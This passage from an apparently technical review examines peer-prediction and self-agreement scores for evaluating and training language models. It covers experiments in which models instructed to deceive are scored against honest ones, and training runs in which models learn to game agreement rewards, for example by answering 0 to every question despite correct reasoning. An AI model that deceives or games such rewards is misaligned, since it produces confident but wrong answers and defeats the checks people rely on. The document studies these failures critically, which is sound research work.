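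of each. Here, *K* measures how strongly answers depend on each other and how much beliefs differ, *A* is the number of possible answers and *δ* is the chance of failure. Suppose *K* is 1, *ε* is 0.1, *δ* is 5% and there are only four possible answers. The formula then requires about 720 participants and 720 experts. Most of the experiments used two to six participants and one expert. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so smaller groups may be enough, but the theorem doesn't predict that they will be.

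The main test of accuracy used Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters as participants and a model with 7 billion as the expert. They answered about 37,000 questions on 85 subjects. The larger models tended to score higher. Across subjects, the correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.50. It was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

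Each point in these correlations is one model's result in one subject. A correlation can therefore be high partly because all the models are more accurate and score higher in the same easy subjects, which wouldn't help anyone choose between models. Qiu and colleagues also compared pairs of models and found that a larger gap in score went with a larger gap in accuracy. This is better evidence that the score ranks models by accuracy, but it comes from only three models of very different sizes in one family.

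Whether the score separates right answers from wrong ones depends heavily on the expert. The next table gives the correlation between each answer's score and whether the answer was right, for four smaller participants. The last column shows the result when the same expert simply judged each answer.

| Expert's size (billions of parameters) | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
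| 0.36 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, wrong answers scored higher than right ones on average. Qiu and colleagues call the low correlations between score and correctness a statistical artifact, because a correlation with a yes-or-no quantity can't reach 1 even if the score separates right and wrong answers perfectly. That limit exists, but it is about 0.80 if the scores are normally distributed and half of the answers are right, so it can't explain correlations below 0.2 or a negative one.

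They suggest that a strong expert can work out the answer alone, so it learns little from the clue, while a weak expert depends on the clue and reacts strongly to the clue's quality. This would explain why the correlation shrinks towards zero as the expert improves, but it is less clear why the correlation should become negative. They advise trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers and choosing the best, which tests statistical validity in a way the theorems can't replace.

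### Models told to deceive

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the score penalizes deception. They ran the same model twice, once told to answer honestly and once told to deceive, and counted how often the honest version scored higher. It did so significantly more than half of the time in 34 of the 36 combinations of expert and participant, and on up to 81% of questions. With one expert, it scored higher only 44% of the time.

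When Qiu and colleagues varied the sizes of the models in larger groups, they found weaker experts detected deception better. The score still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size, but direct judging did worse than guessing when the participants were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, because the deceptive answers fooled the judge. The same pattern appeared with a model that ordinary training on human ratings had taught to mislead people.

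These models follow a fixed instruction rather than respond to the score, so the experiment resembles Lu and colleagues' test with degraded reviews. It doesn't show how a model would behave if it had information about the score and adjusted its output to raise it.

The number of deceptive participants also matters. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, the score favoured honesty when one participant was deceptive and deception when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, Qiu and colleagues found that a given participant would, on the whole, have scored higher by being honest while the others stayed the same, however many of the others were deceptive. They also compared the scores of honest and deceptive participants in the same group, and the results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

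An incentive guarantee covers what a participant would gain by changing its own answer, but an evaluator choosing between models needs to compare scores across models. In this experiment, the incentive to be truthful held even when the majority was deceptive, but the ranking became unreliable.

Qiu and colleagues write that theory alone would lead one to expect the score to work only for models trained on it. They tested it on ordinary models because training an ordinary Llama model on the score had barely changed the model, which suggested to them that the score might work without training. The theoretical expectation is right about the equilibrium, but the data-processing inequality applies to any model, trained on the score or not, if the expert's probabilities are accurate.

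The theory therefore gives some reason to expect an honest version of a model to outscore a deceptive one, but much less reason to expect the scores to rank different models correctly. The experts were small language models whose probabilities were surely inaccurate, so even the success with deceptive models had to be shown by experiment.

### When the respondents are people

People can change their reports when they learn about the rewards, so a guarantee could matter a great deal for them. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues ran the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction, in which several players reported repeatedly and in real time. But honesty was only one of the game's equilibria, and the players coordinated on uninformative reports instead.

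Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, note that the truthful equilibrium typically doesn't give the highest expected score. In Miller and colleagues' product-rating example, buyers who are all honest score −0.63 on average under the logarithmic rule. If everyone always says "good", each report is scored as a 71% forecast that the next one will be "good", and each buyer scores −0.34. A buyer who switches to "bad" scores −0.62, so nobody gains by changing alone, even though the ratings carry no information about the product.

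Rewards can also improve reports. Burrell and Schoenebeck describe an experiment by Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca (2016), who offered students extra credit for grading quizzes in a course on artificial intelligence. Students whose credit depended on a peer prediction score graded more accurately than those under simpler schemes. The experiment doesn't show whether these students manipulated the grades they gave less or worked harder, and only the first would be due to the truthfulness guarantee.

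People may misreport even when honest reporting is their best strategy and nobody else's behaviour affects their reward. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested a rule that scores forecasts against the actual outcome. A better forecast raises the chance of winning a fixed prize, so honesty is best for anyone who wants the prize, whatever their attitude to risk. Participants nevertheless tended to report probabilities too close to the middle of the scale, and did so more often when the experimenters gave them information about the incentives.

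## Why do incentive properties matter again once a model is trained on the score?

Training on a score moves a model towards the highest-scoring behaviour it can reach, whether or not that behaviour is accurate. When an evaluator only scores finished models, nothing moves them towards the highest possible score, so it hardly matters what that score would require. Game theorists call the policy that scores highest, given what everyone else does, a *best response*. People find a best response by thinking about rewards, but a trained model can end up near one without intending anything.

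Incentive proofs are about best responses, so they apply to training too. Training can stop only where no small change to the parameters raises the expected score. If developers also train the peers, all the models must reach such a point together, which is roughly an equilibrium. Equilibrium analysis therefore describes where training can stop, but not which of these points it will reach. The effect on the model depends on whether developers only use the score to choose between models, train the model against fixed peers, or train it against peers that also learn.

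### Choosing between finished models

Developers often save many checkpoints or try many prompts, then keep whichever scores best. This creates some selection pressure even when the model is not strategic, because the score determines which answers people see.

Suppose the score and accuracy are jointly normal with correlation *r*. A model that is *k* standard deviations above average on the score is then expected to be *rk* standard deviations above average on accuracy. The best of 20 random checkpoints is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations up on the score. If *r* is 0.6 and the checkpoints' accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points, choosing by score gains

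0.6 × 1.87 × 2 ≈ 2.2 points.

Choosing by accuracy itself would have gained 3.7 points. The difference is a mild case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people optimize it. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 classification of the law's variants calls this one *regressional*, meaning that selecting the highest score also selects for noise that happened to raise it.

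This selection still helps as long as *r* is positive, but selection pressure grows slowly with the number of candidates. The best of 1,000 checkpoints is only 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. *r* also has to be the correlation among the candidates themselves. With the 0.12 that Ramaswamy and colleagues found among their strongest models, the gain in the example shrinks to less than half a point. If *r* is negative, choosing by score gives a worse result than choosing at random, and the loss grows with the number of candidates.

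If developers also train variants of the winner and choose again, the selection pressure accumulates with each round, and selection becomes a slow form of training. The Scientist AI design includes a rule, called consequence-invariant training, against favouring a predictor for the effects of its answers. This rule doesn't by itself prevent the build-up, because engineers can compute agreement or consistency on a fixed dataset.

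### Training against fixed peers

A model trained to agree with peers that never change learns to predict them. How bad this is depends on whether their errors are predictable.

Suppose a peer gives the right answer with probability 70% on every yes-or-no question, and nothing about a question indicates when the peer will be wrong. A model trained to agree with the peer does best by giving the peer's more likely answer, which is always the right one. The model can therefore become perfectly accurate, even though its agreement rate can't exceed 70%.

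The peer from an earlier example is right 90% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 20% of the time on the rest, where a misconception misleads it. A perfectly accurate model agrees with this peer on 76% of questions. A model that has learned the misconception agrees on 88% but is right on only 80%. If training reaches this best response, a model ends at 80% accuracy whether it started at 60% or 95% on both kinds of question. Its score rises to 88% in either case, from 55% if it started at 60% accuracy and from 73% if it started at 95%.

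A proper scoring rule doesn't solve the problem if the peer's report is used in place of the outcome. In the earlier example of a peer that errs 20% of the time, a model trained on the Brier rule would learn to output 74% for events that have a 90% chance of happening.

Jurca and Faltings (2005) make a similar point about Miller and colleagues' method in *Eliminating Undesired Equilibrium Points from Incentive Compatible Reputation Mechanisms*, a technical report on product ratings. Respondents always have an incentive to approximate the other person's report as closely as possible. Honest reporting achieves this if the respondents and the scorer share a view of how reports are related, but a respondent with a different view may gain by misreporting. A trained model could likewise gain by misreporting if it picks up anything about the peer's habits that the scorer hasn't allowed for.

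### Training on agreement with the model's own samples

Developers can also reward a model for agreeing with its other answers to the same question. The peers are then copies of the model, so they change whenever it does.

In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) model this kind of training as a continuous change in the probabilities of the possible answers to a single question. An answer's reward is the probability that another sample matches it. In one idealized version of reinforcement learning, each answer's probability grows at a rate equal to its reward minus the average reward. This is the replicator equation, which biologists use for competing species.

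With two options, let *p* be the probability of the right answer. Its reward is *p*, the wrong answer's reward is 1 − *p*, and the average reward is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Substituting these into the equation gives

d*p*/d*t* = *p*[*p* − *p*² − (1 − *p*)²] = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1).

The right-hand side is positive when *p* is above one half and negative when it is below, so the initial majority wins. An even split is also a resting point, but an unstable one, since any lead for either answer will grow. A more common version of the algorithm multiplies the speed by 2*p*(1 − *p*), which changes how long this takes but not which answer wins.

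Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives the right answer with probability 0.8 on 70 of them and with probability 0.4 on the other 30. Solving the equation for both groups gives the following path.

| | Start | When accuracy peaks | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 70 questions | 80% | 95% | 100% |
| Accuracy on the 30 questions | 40% | 25% | 0% |
| Accuracy overall | 68% | 74% | 70% |
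| Agreement on the 70 questions | 0.68 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Agreement on the 30 questions | 0.52 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

Accuracy ends two points higher, but a majority vote among the original model's samples would have been right on the same 70 questions, so training has only made single answers as good as that vote. The original model's agreement rate could also be used to distinguish the questions the majority got right from those it got wrong. After training, the model is equally certain about both groups, so its agreement rate no longer gives any information about accuracy.

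A developer also can't tell from the score when to stop training. Agreement is still rising when accuracy peaks at 74%, so picking the checkpoint with the highest agreement yields one with 70% accuracy. Other models do much worse. If the sizes of the two groups were reversed, accuracy would fall from 52% to 30% under the same equation.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same endpoint for the majority-vote reward, which gives one point to the most common answer and nothing to the others. In its analysis, a penalty of strength *β* discourages large steps away from the current model, and each complete update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by *e* to the power of 1/*β*. If *β* is 1, the majority answer's probability rises from 60% to 80% after one update and to 92% after two.

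He and colleagues prove that the probability converges to 1, assuming that the same answer stays in the majority throughout and that every step raises its probability. Real training takes smaller steps than complete updates, and a probability that rises at every step could still level off below 1. The second assumption has to rule that out too. The result also depends on measuring the penalty from the latest version of the model. If developers measured it from the original version, the optimum would multiply the initial odds only once, and the answer in the example would stop at 80%.

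*PowerFlow* (2026) proves a similar theorem without assuming that the majority stays the same. It requires that every answer starts with a nonzero probability and that one is the most likely. The theorem averages over all the samples the model might draw, so it doesn't cover random variation in an actual run. If two answers start with nearly equal probabilities, a few early samples could determine which one becomes dominant. With two samples per batch and random tie-breaking, an answer's expected majority-vote reward is its own probability, so the reward in the worked example is a special case.

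One remedy is to keep the model's answers varied. This can keep the right answer among the samples, but it can't move it ahead of a wrong answer that the model gives more often. Hwang and Hwang show that when training treats all answers alike, it preserves the order of their probabilities. They also study a term that pulls the probabilities towards being equal. With ten possible answers and a strength below 0.10, the model still settles on whichever answer was most likely at the start. Above 0.28, it ends up giving every answer the same probability. In between, the outcome depends on the starting probabilities.

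Reversing a wrong majority takes a signal that favours the right answer. Suppose a share *s* of the reward comes from a checker that is right with probability *a*, however the model's samples vote. The log-odds of the right answer then change at the rate

(1 − *s*)(2*p* − 1) + *s*(2*a* − 1).

On the 30 questions where *p* starts at 0.4, a perfect checker has to supply more than a sixth of the reward, and one that is right 70% of the time more than a third. For a question that never resolves, the hard part is finding a checker whose errors differ from the model's.

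### Equilibria that carry no information

In the worked example, the model starts from what it knows about each question, but respondents who ignore the question can also agree perfectly. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, point out that a model can earn the majority-vote reward by answering "0" to every maths problem. The equation above allows this only if "0" was already the most likely answer to each problem, but it treats questions separately. Real models use the same parameters for all questions, so training on one can change the answer to another.

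In an uninformative equilibrium, all respondents ignore what they know and none would gain by changing alone. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, show that it is virtually impossible to design a scoring method for unverifiable answers that has no such equilibrium. They consider people who share prior beliefs, have different private evidence and answer without communicating. If everyone else's report is unrelated to the evidence, a respondent's own evidence can't help her predict those reports, so she loses nothing by ignoring it. The equilibrium may require respondents to choose their reports at random.

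When two respondents each see one of two possible signals about a single task, and a method asks them only for that signal, any such method that makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium with a higher payoff. Shnayder and colleagues attribute this result to a second paper from 2005, Jurca and Faltings's *Enforcing Truthful Strategies in Incentive Compatible Reputation Mechanisms*.

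These conditions leave room for better designs. The Dasgupta–Ghosh scheme avoids the result by using several tasks. Kong and colleagues avoid it on a single task with a modified peer prediction score that needs reports from many respondents. If one signal is more common than the other, they can generally make honest reporting score higher than every other equilibrium, although the uninformative equilibria still exist.

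However, training makes small changes from wherever the model starts, so it doesn't necessarily end at the equilibrium with the highest payoff. In Miller and colleagues' product-rating example with the logarithmic rule, suppose some disappointed buyers say "good" anyway. If fewer than about 20% of them do this, another disappointed buyer scores best by honestly saying "bad". Above 20%, she scores better by saying "good". A group of models that starts out misreporting 25% of its bad experiences would therefore tend to learn to call everything good, even though honesty is an equilibrium. Shnayder and colleagues report that, in simulations with the replicator equation, honesty was much more stable under scores that give it the highest payoff.

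A reward can therefore make honest respondents less honest. Kong and colleagues report that participants in Gao and colleagues' experiment told the truth more often when paid a flat fee than when paid by peer prediction.

Some ground truth can remove the bad equilibria. In an example from Jurca and Faltings's technical report, the method scores each customer's rating against another customer's. If all customers report good service, each expects 0.95 points. An honest customer expects 0.79 after good service and 0.82 after bad. The method could sometimes compare a rating with a trusted report instead. By their formulas, always reporting good service earns a lower average score than honesty once trusted reports make up about 41% of the comparisons, and it stops being an equilibrium at about 65%. These shares are high for questions without ground truth, although they depend on the scoring rule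 and the example's probabilities.

### What happens when the peers learn

Rewarding agreement can also lose information that both respondents have. Waggoner and Chen give the example of two people labelling a photograph of a woodcock. A person who recognizes the species may still type "bird", because the other person may not know it. They prove that a mechanism that rewards agreement has an equilibrium in which both report what is common knowledge between them, meaning what both know, both know that both know, and so on.

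Waggoner and Chen show that repeated best responses lead to this equilibrium if the players report the average of an uncertain quantity. But if they report the more likely of two outcomes, the process can end with both players always naming one outcome even though both know that the other is almost certain.

*Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) analyses two agents who learn from experience while repeatedly playing a peer prediction game. An agent has *no regret* if, in the long run, no fixed strategy would have earned it noticeably more per round. The paper proves that having no regret is not enough to ensure truthful reporting, because for any score that depends on a fixed number of recent rounds, some no-regret agents follow a prearranged sequence of reports and ignore their evidence.

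They get a better result for the Dasgupta–Ghosh scheme by restricting how the agents learn. Each agent chooses between honesty, reversing every answer, always saying "yes" and always saying "no", based only on what each option would have earned so far. Always saying "yes" earns a point when the peer says "yes" and loses one if the peer said "yes" in the round before. These gains and losses cancel, so the total stays between −1 and 1, but the totals for honesty and reversal can grow large. If both agents have done well with honesty, each becomes more likely to use it again, which makes honesty earn more for the other.

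Under the theorem's conditions, both agents eventually settle on honesty or both settle on reversal. The conditions include that tasks are independent, that each signal has two possible values, that the agents' signals are positively correlated, and that the agents come to choose a clearly better option almost every time. The simulations published with the proof drew signals from a distribution that violates one of the assumptions, so the result depends on the proof.

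Training can change which features of a question a model's answer depends on, so the model isn't limited to four strategies for reporting fixed evidence. Shnayder and colleagues cite a warning by Gao and others that respondents may score higher by coordinating on some unintended source of information than by being honest. Suppose two models learn to say "yes" whenever a question has an even number of words, as half of questions do. They always agree on the same question and agree on half of all pairs of different questions, so the Dasgupta–Ghosh scheme gives each of them 0.5 points, compared with an expected 0.195 for the honest respondents in Shnayder and colleagues' example. The scheme is strongly truthful, but its proof covers only ways of reporting the intended evidence.

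### From a correlation across models to a single training run

Training a model on a score will not necessarily make it more accurate, even if the score has a high correlation with accuracy across many existing models. The correlation depends on how those models happen to differ, whereas training changes whatever raises the score fastest.

Suppose models differ only in ability and conformity. Accuracy equals ability minus conformity, and the score equals ability plus twice the conformity. If ability has a standard deviation of 10 points across models, conformity has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the two are uncorrelated, then the correlation between score and accuracy is 0.96, so choosing between these models by score works very well.

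If we now train one of these models on the same score, and training changes each quantity in proportion to its effect on the score, conformity rises by two points for every point of ability. The score then rises by five points while accuracy falls by one. Score and accuracy are therefore perfectly negatively correlated during training, even though they are almost perfectly correlated across the models. In practice, the direction of change also depends on how easily training can change each quantity, and it may be much easier to train a model to repeat a common answer than to forecast better.

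Manheim and Garrabrant call it *causal* Goodhart when a measure correlates with a goal but raising the measure doesn't bring the goal about. Consistency checks are probably an example, because making forecasters more consistent didn't reliably improve their accuracy in Paleka and colleagues' tests.

The *extremal* variant concerns scores outside the range in which anyone measured the correlation. Before training in the worked example, agreement was 0.68 on one group of questions and 0.52 on the other, and the group with higher agreement had better answers. That relationship was real, but we can't infer from it how good the answers are when a model's agreement is 1.00 on every question. Such a model would be very rare among ordinary models, but training on agreement normally ends by producing one.

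The remaining variant, *adversarial* Goodhart, requires somebody with other goals who exploits the measure. A non-strategic model doesn't do that, but it can still end up behaving as a cheating respondent would.

A developer can test for these failures by measuring accuracy on resolved questions at several points in the same training run. He and colleagues did this and found that accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. A correlation measured on other models can't replace this test.

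## What happened when models were trained on their own agreement or consistency?

Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and science problems, because researchers can withhold the answers during training and then use them to measure accuracy. Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself often made it more accurate at first. In many experiments, accuracy then levelled off or fell, although the model agreed with itself more than ever.

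### Early gains

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced *test-time reinforcement learning*, which uses the majority-vote reward to train a model on the questions it will be tested on, without their answers. They report that a trained model can beat the majority vote that supplied its reward and comes close to a model trained on the same questions with the true answers.

The first of these results is possible because training on one question can correct the majority answer to another. The equation in the previous section does not include this effect.

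The second result varies by test. *From the Inside Out* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared training on majority votes with training on true answers, using Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. AIME 2024 and AMC are sets of competition problems. The last column, calculated from the paper's results, shows the gain from majority votes as a share of the gain from true answers.

| Test | Before training | Majority votes | True answers | Share of the gain |
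|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 7.5% | 22.1% | 62.7% | 26% |
| AMC | 33.1% | 52.3% | 82.6% | 39% |
| MATH-500 | 59.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% | 67% |

The figures for the model trained on true answers are an upper limit rather than a fair estimate of ability, since it could memorize the test answers. Still, training on majority votes captured more of the possible gain where the model started out more accurate, as one would expect if training mostly reinforces existing majorities.

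Zuo and colleagues use what they call a "lucky hit" to explain why accuracy on AIME tripled even though the model began with only 7.5% of its answers right. Suppose that 4 of 16 samples give the same wrong answer, 2 give the right answer, and the other 10 give ten different wrong answers. The vote picks a wrong answer, but those 10 samples still earn 0 points, as they should, so 10 of the 16 rewards are correct. The explanation also implies that the benefit is temporary, because once 15 of the 16 samples give the same wrong answer, at most one reward is correct.

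Some early gains may not have come from the votes. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, cite earlier work in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes worked as well as true ones. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), which tries to explain when majority votes can replace verified answers, also lists contamination (the model had already seen the test questions) as a possible source of gains. It calls the question of when label-free training works unsettled. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that there is no formal account of when the votes are reliable.

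### Agreement rises and accuracy doesn't follow

Yang and colleagues also tracked how often Qwen2.5-7B gave its most common answer while it trained on AIME 2024. With majority votes, this share rose much faster than with true answers and soon reached its upper limit. Accuracy levelled off at around step 125, far below the level reached with true answers. They dispute that lucky hits are a good sign and blame the reward for making the model settle too early. Their own method gives less weight to questions on which the model already produces very few different answers, and uses the model's confidence to improve the votes. It raised average accuracy on the three tests from 51.6% to about 53%, but most of the gap to training with true answers remained.

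Accuracy can also fall. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat and colleagues (2025) trained models on majority votes over their own answers, recalculated as the models changed. They expected the votes to remain a useful signal as long as the majority answer was more accurate than a single answer. But training closes this gap by making a model give its majority answer more often, and once it always does, it has nothing left to learn from the votes. Rahman and colleagues cite this study as evidence that prolonged training on such rewards can end in collapse.

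*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that accuracy declined sharply in Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the larger Qwen3-8B-Base when they were trained with majority votes on MATH, a set of competition problems. In the same experiments, accuracy stayed stable when models were rewarded for agreement between their answers to a question and a rephrased version of it. This reward makes it harder to earn points through habits that depend on the wording, but it doesn't remove the uninformative equilibrium, since a model that gives the same answer to every question also agrees with itself across rephrasings.

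### The same answer to every question

The clearest collapse occurred in experiments by Rahman and colleagues, who trained several small models on 1,024 questions per subject. For each question, the model wrote 16 solutions. They used the most common answer as the label and trained the model on the first 8 solutions. Qwen2.5-3B, trained on physics, chemistry and biology questions, improved at first but collapsed after 500 steps. By then, at 64 questions per step, it had gone through the whole set about 31 times.

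Two solutions from step 846 show what the model had learned. One question asked how to prepare a sugar solution of a given concentration with 100 grams of water. The model worked out that this takes 68.4 grams of sucrose, which is correct, and then gave its final answer as 0. The other question asked for the maximum speed of a wheel driven by one torque and slowed by another. The model derived the correct formula and again answered 0. Both solutions earned the full reward because all the other samples also said 0. (The step numbers are puzzling, since an appendix says that every run had 496 updates, but this doesn't affect what the solutions show.)

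This is the uninformative equilibrium that Zhang and colleagues had warned about. The model still had the relevant knowledge, but training had disconnected its answers from it. At the start, 0 was probably not the most common answer to every one of these questions. More plausibly, it was common on some of them, and making it more likely there also made it more likely on the others.

Other models failed less dramatically. Qwen2.5-1.5B's reward on science questions rose sharply, and its accuracy then fell. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics as its reward rose. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had received extra training on mathematical text, improved and stayed stable with majority votes. Even these experiments used some ground truth, because Rahman and colleagues had kept only questions that the model answered correctly between 1 and 15 times out of 16, which a developer without answers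 couldn't do.

A related experiment suggests that wrong labels alone don't explain the collapse. Rahman and colleagues took questions labelled with their true answers, replaced a fraction of those labels with the model's own most common wrong answer, and kept the labels fixed during training. Replacing up to 30% made little difference in most cases. The Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with 70% of the labels wrong, whereas Llama got worse once 50% were wrong. A model trained on majority votes can earn a full reward by answering 0 to everything, because the labels change with its answers, but fixed labels prevent this.

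Rahman and colleagues also found that training on majority votes improved Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy if they first trained it on about 52 billion tokens (word fragments) of mathematical text, and then on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. The ordinary Instruct version's accuracy stayed flat or declined under the same reward. They attribute the difference to whether a model's reasoning supports its final answer. Models that reached right answers through irrelevant steps tended to memorize instead of learning methods that worked on new questions.

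Zhang and colleagues build this connection into the reward by scoring the steps of a solution as well as its answer. At each step, they calculate which of the sampled final answers the model gives the highest probability. In correct solutions, this tends to be the solution's own answer early and consistently, so their reward favours that pattern. A solution that derives 68.4 grams but gives 0 as its final answer should then score badly, at least until the model also changes its reasoning. On the MATH benchmark, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached 51.2% when trained with this reward and 51.8% when trained with true answers. But a model that has learned a misconception could also reason consistently towards a wrong answer and score well.

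### When the model also writes the questions

A model that writes its own tasks can raise its agreement without changing how it answers. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) tried to teach models to recognize what they can and can't do. The model proposed tasks that it considered feasible or infeasible, then judged each one eight times. The reward was the share of judgements that matched the majority.

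In spot checks, Kale and Dhami found that tasks were becoming either too simple or needlessly complex, and that certain words made agreement more likely. For example, a text-only model will always call image-generation tasks infeasible. They added filters to remove tasks with such keywords, near-duplicates of earlier tasks and badly formed sentences. A forecaster that chose its own questions could get the same easy agreement by asking ones with obvious answers, such as whether next year will have twelve months.

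With the filters, the results improved over 30 rounds of training. On a test of consistency between the tasks a model writes and its later judgements of them, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 33.6% to 43.0% and Qwen 2.5 7B from 39.2% to 48.3%. This test measures nearly the same thing as the reward, so its scores are little evidence of whether the judgements are true.

Kale and Dhami also tested the models on an outside benchmark with 500 answerable and 500 unanswerable questions. Llama's F1 score rose from 56.1% to 63.1% and Qwen's from 62.2% to 68.3%. F1 usually combines the share of a class's questions that a model identifies with the share of its identifications that are correct. If these are the usual F1 scores for one of the two classes, a model that put every question in that class would get 66.7%. The gains are therefore modest evidence of better self-knowledge. They compare the trained models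 only with the originals, so it is unclear how much the filters contributed.

### Can exploration prevent collapse?

Hwang and Hwang, whose model of agreement training appeared in the previous section, worked out how much *exploration* (pressure to keep answers varied) is needed to prevent collapse.

For the pull towards equal probabilities, let *c* be its strength and *n* the number of possible answers. Suppose the leading answer has probability *M* and the others share the rest equally. Let *S* be the chance that two samples agree. The agreement reward pushes the leading answer up with a force of *M*(*M* − *S*), and exploration pulls it down with a force of *c*(*M* − 1/*n*). Writing *S* in terms of *M* and setting the two forces equal gives

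*c* = *n*/(*n* − 1) × *M*(1 − *M*).

The right-hand side is largest at *M* = 50%, which gives the upper threshold of 0.28 for ten answers. If *c* is 0.2, the forces balance at about 23.5% and 76.5%. The lower balance point is unstable, so a leading answer that starts at 20% falls back to 10%, the same as all the others, while one that starts at 30% rises to 76.5%. Preventing collapse takes less exploration before any answer has a large lead. Once the leading answer has more than half of the probability, it stays in the lead for any *c* below 0.28.

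These thresholds depend on the reward. For ten answers and groups of 16 samples, Hwang and Hwang calculate that the lower and upper thresholds are about 0.09 and 0.24 for the agreement reward, but 0.36 and 0.77 for the majority-vote reward. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, changes only how fast the model collapses.

The theory was tested on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with 64 multiple-choice questions. Each question had ten options and the model answered with a single letter, so its probabilities could be calculated exactly. In four runs that started from a collapsed model and slowly increased the strength of the pull, the model left its collapsed state at the predicted strength of 0.24 or within one measurement of it. When the strength was kept fixed instead, the model recovered at lower values than predicted. Its answers to most of the questions had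 collapsed onto the same letter, much as Qwen2.5-3B had come to answer 0 to everything. The theory doesn't cover this because it models each question separately.

Because a pull strong enough to rule out collapse leaves the model with no opinion, Hwang and Hwang also studied a bonus for rare answers, similar to one proposed by Du, Huang and Li (2026) in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. An answer that *N* of *G* samples give earns a bonus of *c* × log(*G*/*N*). Consider a nearly collapsed group in which *G* − 1 samples agree and one differs:

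1. The samples that agree each earn 1 + *c* log(*G*/(*G* − 1)).
2. The odd one out earns *c* log *G*.
3. The second amount is larger if *c* log(*G* − 1) is greater than 1.

The bonus therefore has to exceed 1/log(*G* − 1), which is 0.51 for groups of 8 and 0.24 for groups of 64.

The threshold also depends on how the training algorithm scales rewards. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. If seven of eight samples agree, the standard deviation is 0.33, so the division triples the advantage of agreeing. A bonus added after the division has to be about three times as large as one added before it to have the same effect, so a bonus size that works in one program can fail in another.

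Hwang and Hwang tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 problems from MATH-500. They used the answer key to choose the problems so that the model's most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. They counted a problem as collapsed if one answer made up at least 95% of the samples. After 200 steps of majority-vote training without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the problems they tracked had collapsed. With a bonus of 0.6 applied before the division, at most 2% had collapsed, compared with 62% to 77% when the same bonus was applied after it.

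However, preventing collapse didn't make the model's individual answers much more accurate. Before training, 35.4% of them were right. Majority-vote training raised this to 48.1% without the bonus, but only to 36.5% with it. The 48.1% would be expected if the model now gives its original majority answer nearly every time, since that answer was right on half of the problems.

The bonus helped by keeping right answers among the samples. At least one of 32 samples was right on 71.0% of problems with the bonus, compared with 56.1% without it. This is useful only if something can pick out the right answer. A separate model, trained to judge reasoning steps, picked a right answer from 32 samples 56.9% of the time with the bonus, 52.6% without it, and 60.3% when the samples came from the untrained model. With 128 problems, differences of this size may be chance, but there is no sign that training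 helped once a reasonable judge was available.

### Making a forecaster more consistent

Paleka and colleagues tried to improve forecasts by making them more consistent. Their ArbitrageForecaster adjusts a model's answers without changing its parameters. To forecast an event, it asks the model a set of related questions, such as whether the event will happen and whether it won't. It then finds the consistent probabilities that would guarantee the largest profit in bets against the model's original ones, and reports the new probability for the event.

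For two wordings of the same question, this amounts to averaging the forecasts' log-odds. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that answers 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase, and 70% to a paraphrase of that paraphrase. The adjusted forecasts are about 55% for the original question and about 65% for the first paraphrase. They are still inconsistent because each forecast is averaged with that of a different paraphrase. One can repeat the procedure on the adjusted forecasts, but each round doubles the number of queries, so four rounds take 16 queries.

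They applied the method to GPT-4o mini for up to four rounds, using three of their ten checks: negation, paraphrase and *expected evidence*. The last requires the probability of *P* to equal the weighted average of its probabilities if *Q* happens and if *Q* doesn't. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used, most on negation and least on expected evidence. Neither their consistency on other checks nor their Brier scores reliably improved.

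A likely reason is that averaging removes only the differences between a model's answers. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening and a model gives 55% for one wording and 65% for another. The average squared distance from the true probability is 0.093. After the adjustment, both forecasts are about 60%, which is perfectly consistent, but the squared distance falls only to 0.089 because nearly all of the error was common to both answers.

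The choice of checks may also have mattered. Paleka and colleagues chose them partly because of cost and partly because theory suggested they would improve consistency. They left out the conditional check, which had tracked accuracy best, and included the expected evidence check, whose correlations with Brier scores were only 0.20 and −0.11. A forecaster can also pass all three chosen checks by answering 50% to every question. The experiment therefore leaves open whether adjusting forecasts with the conditional check would help.

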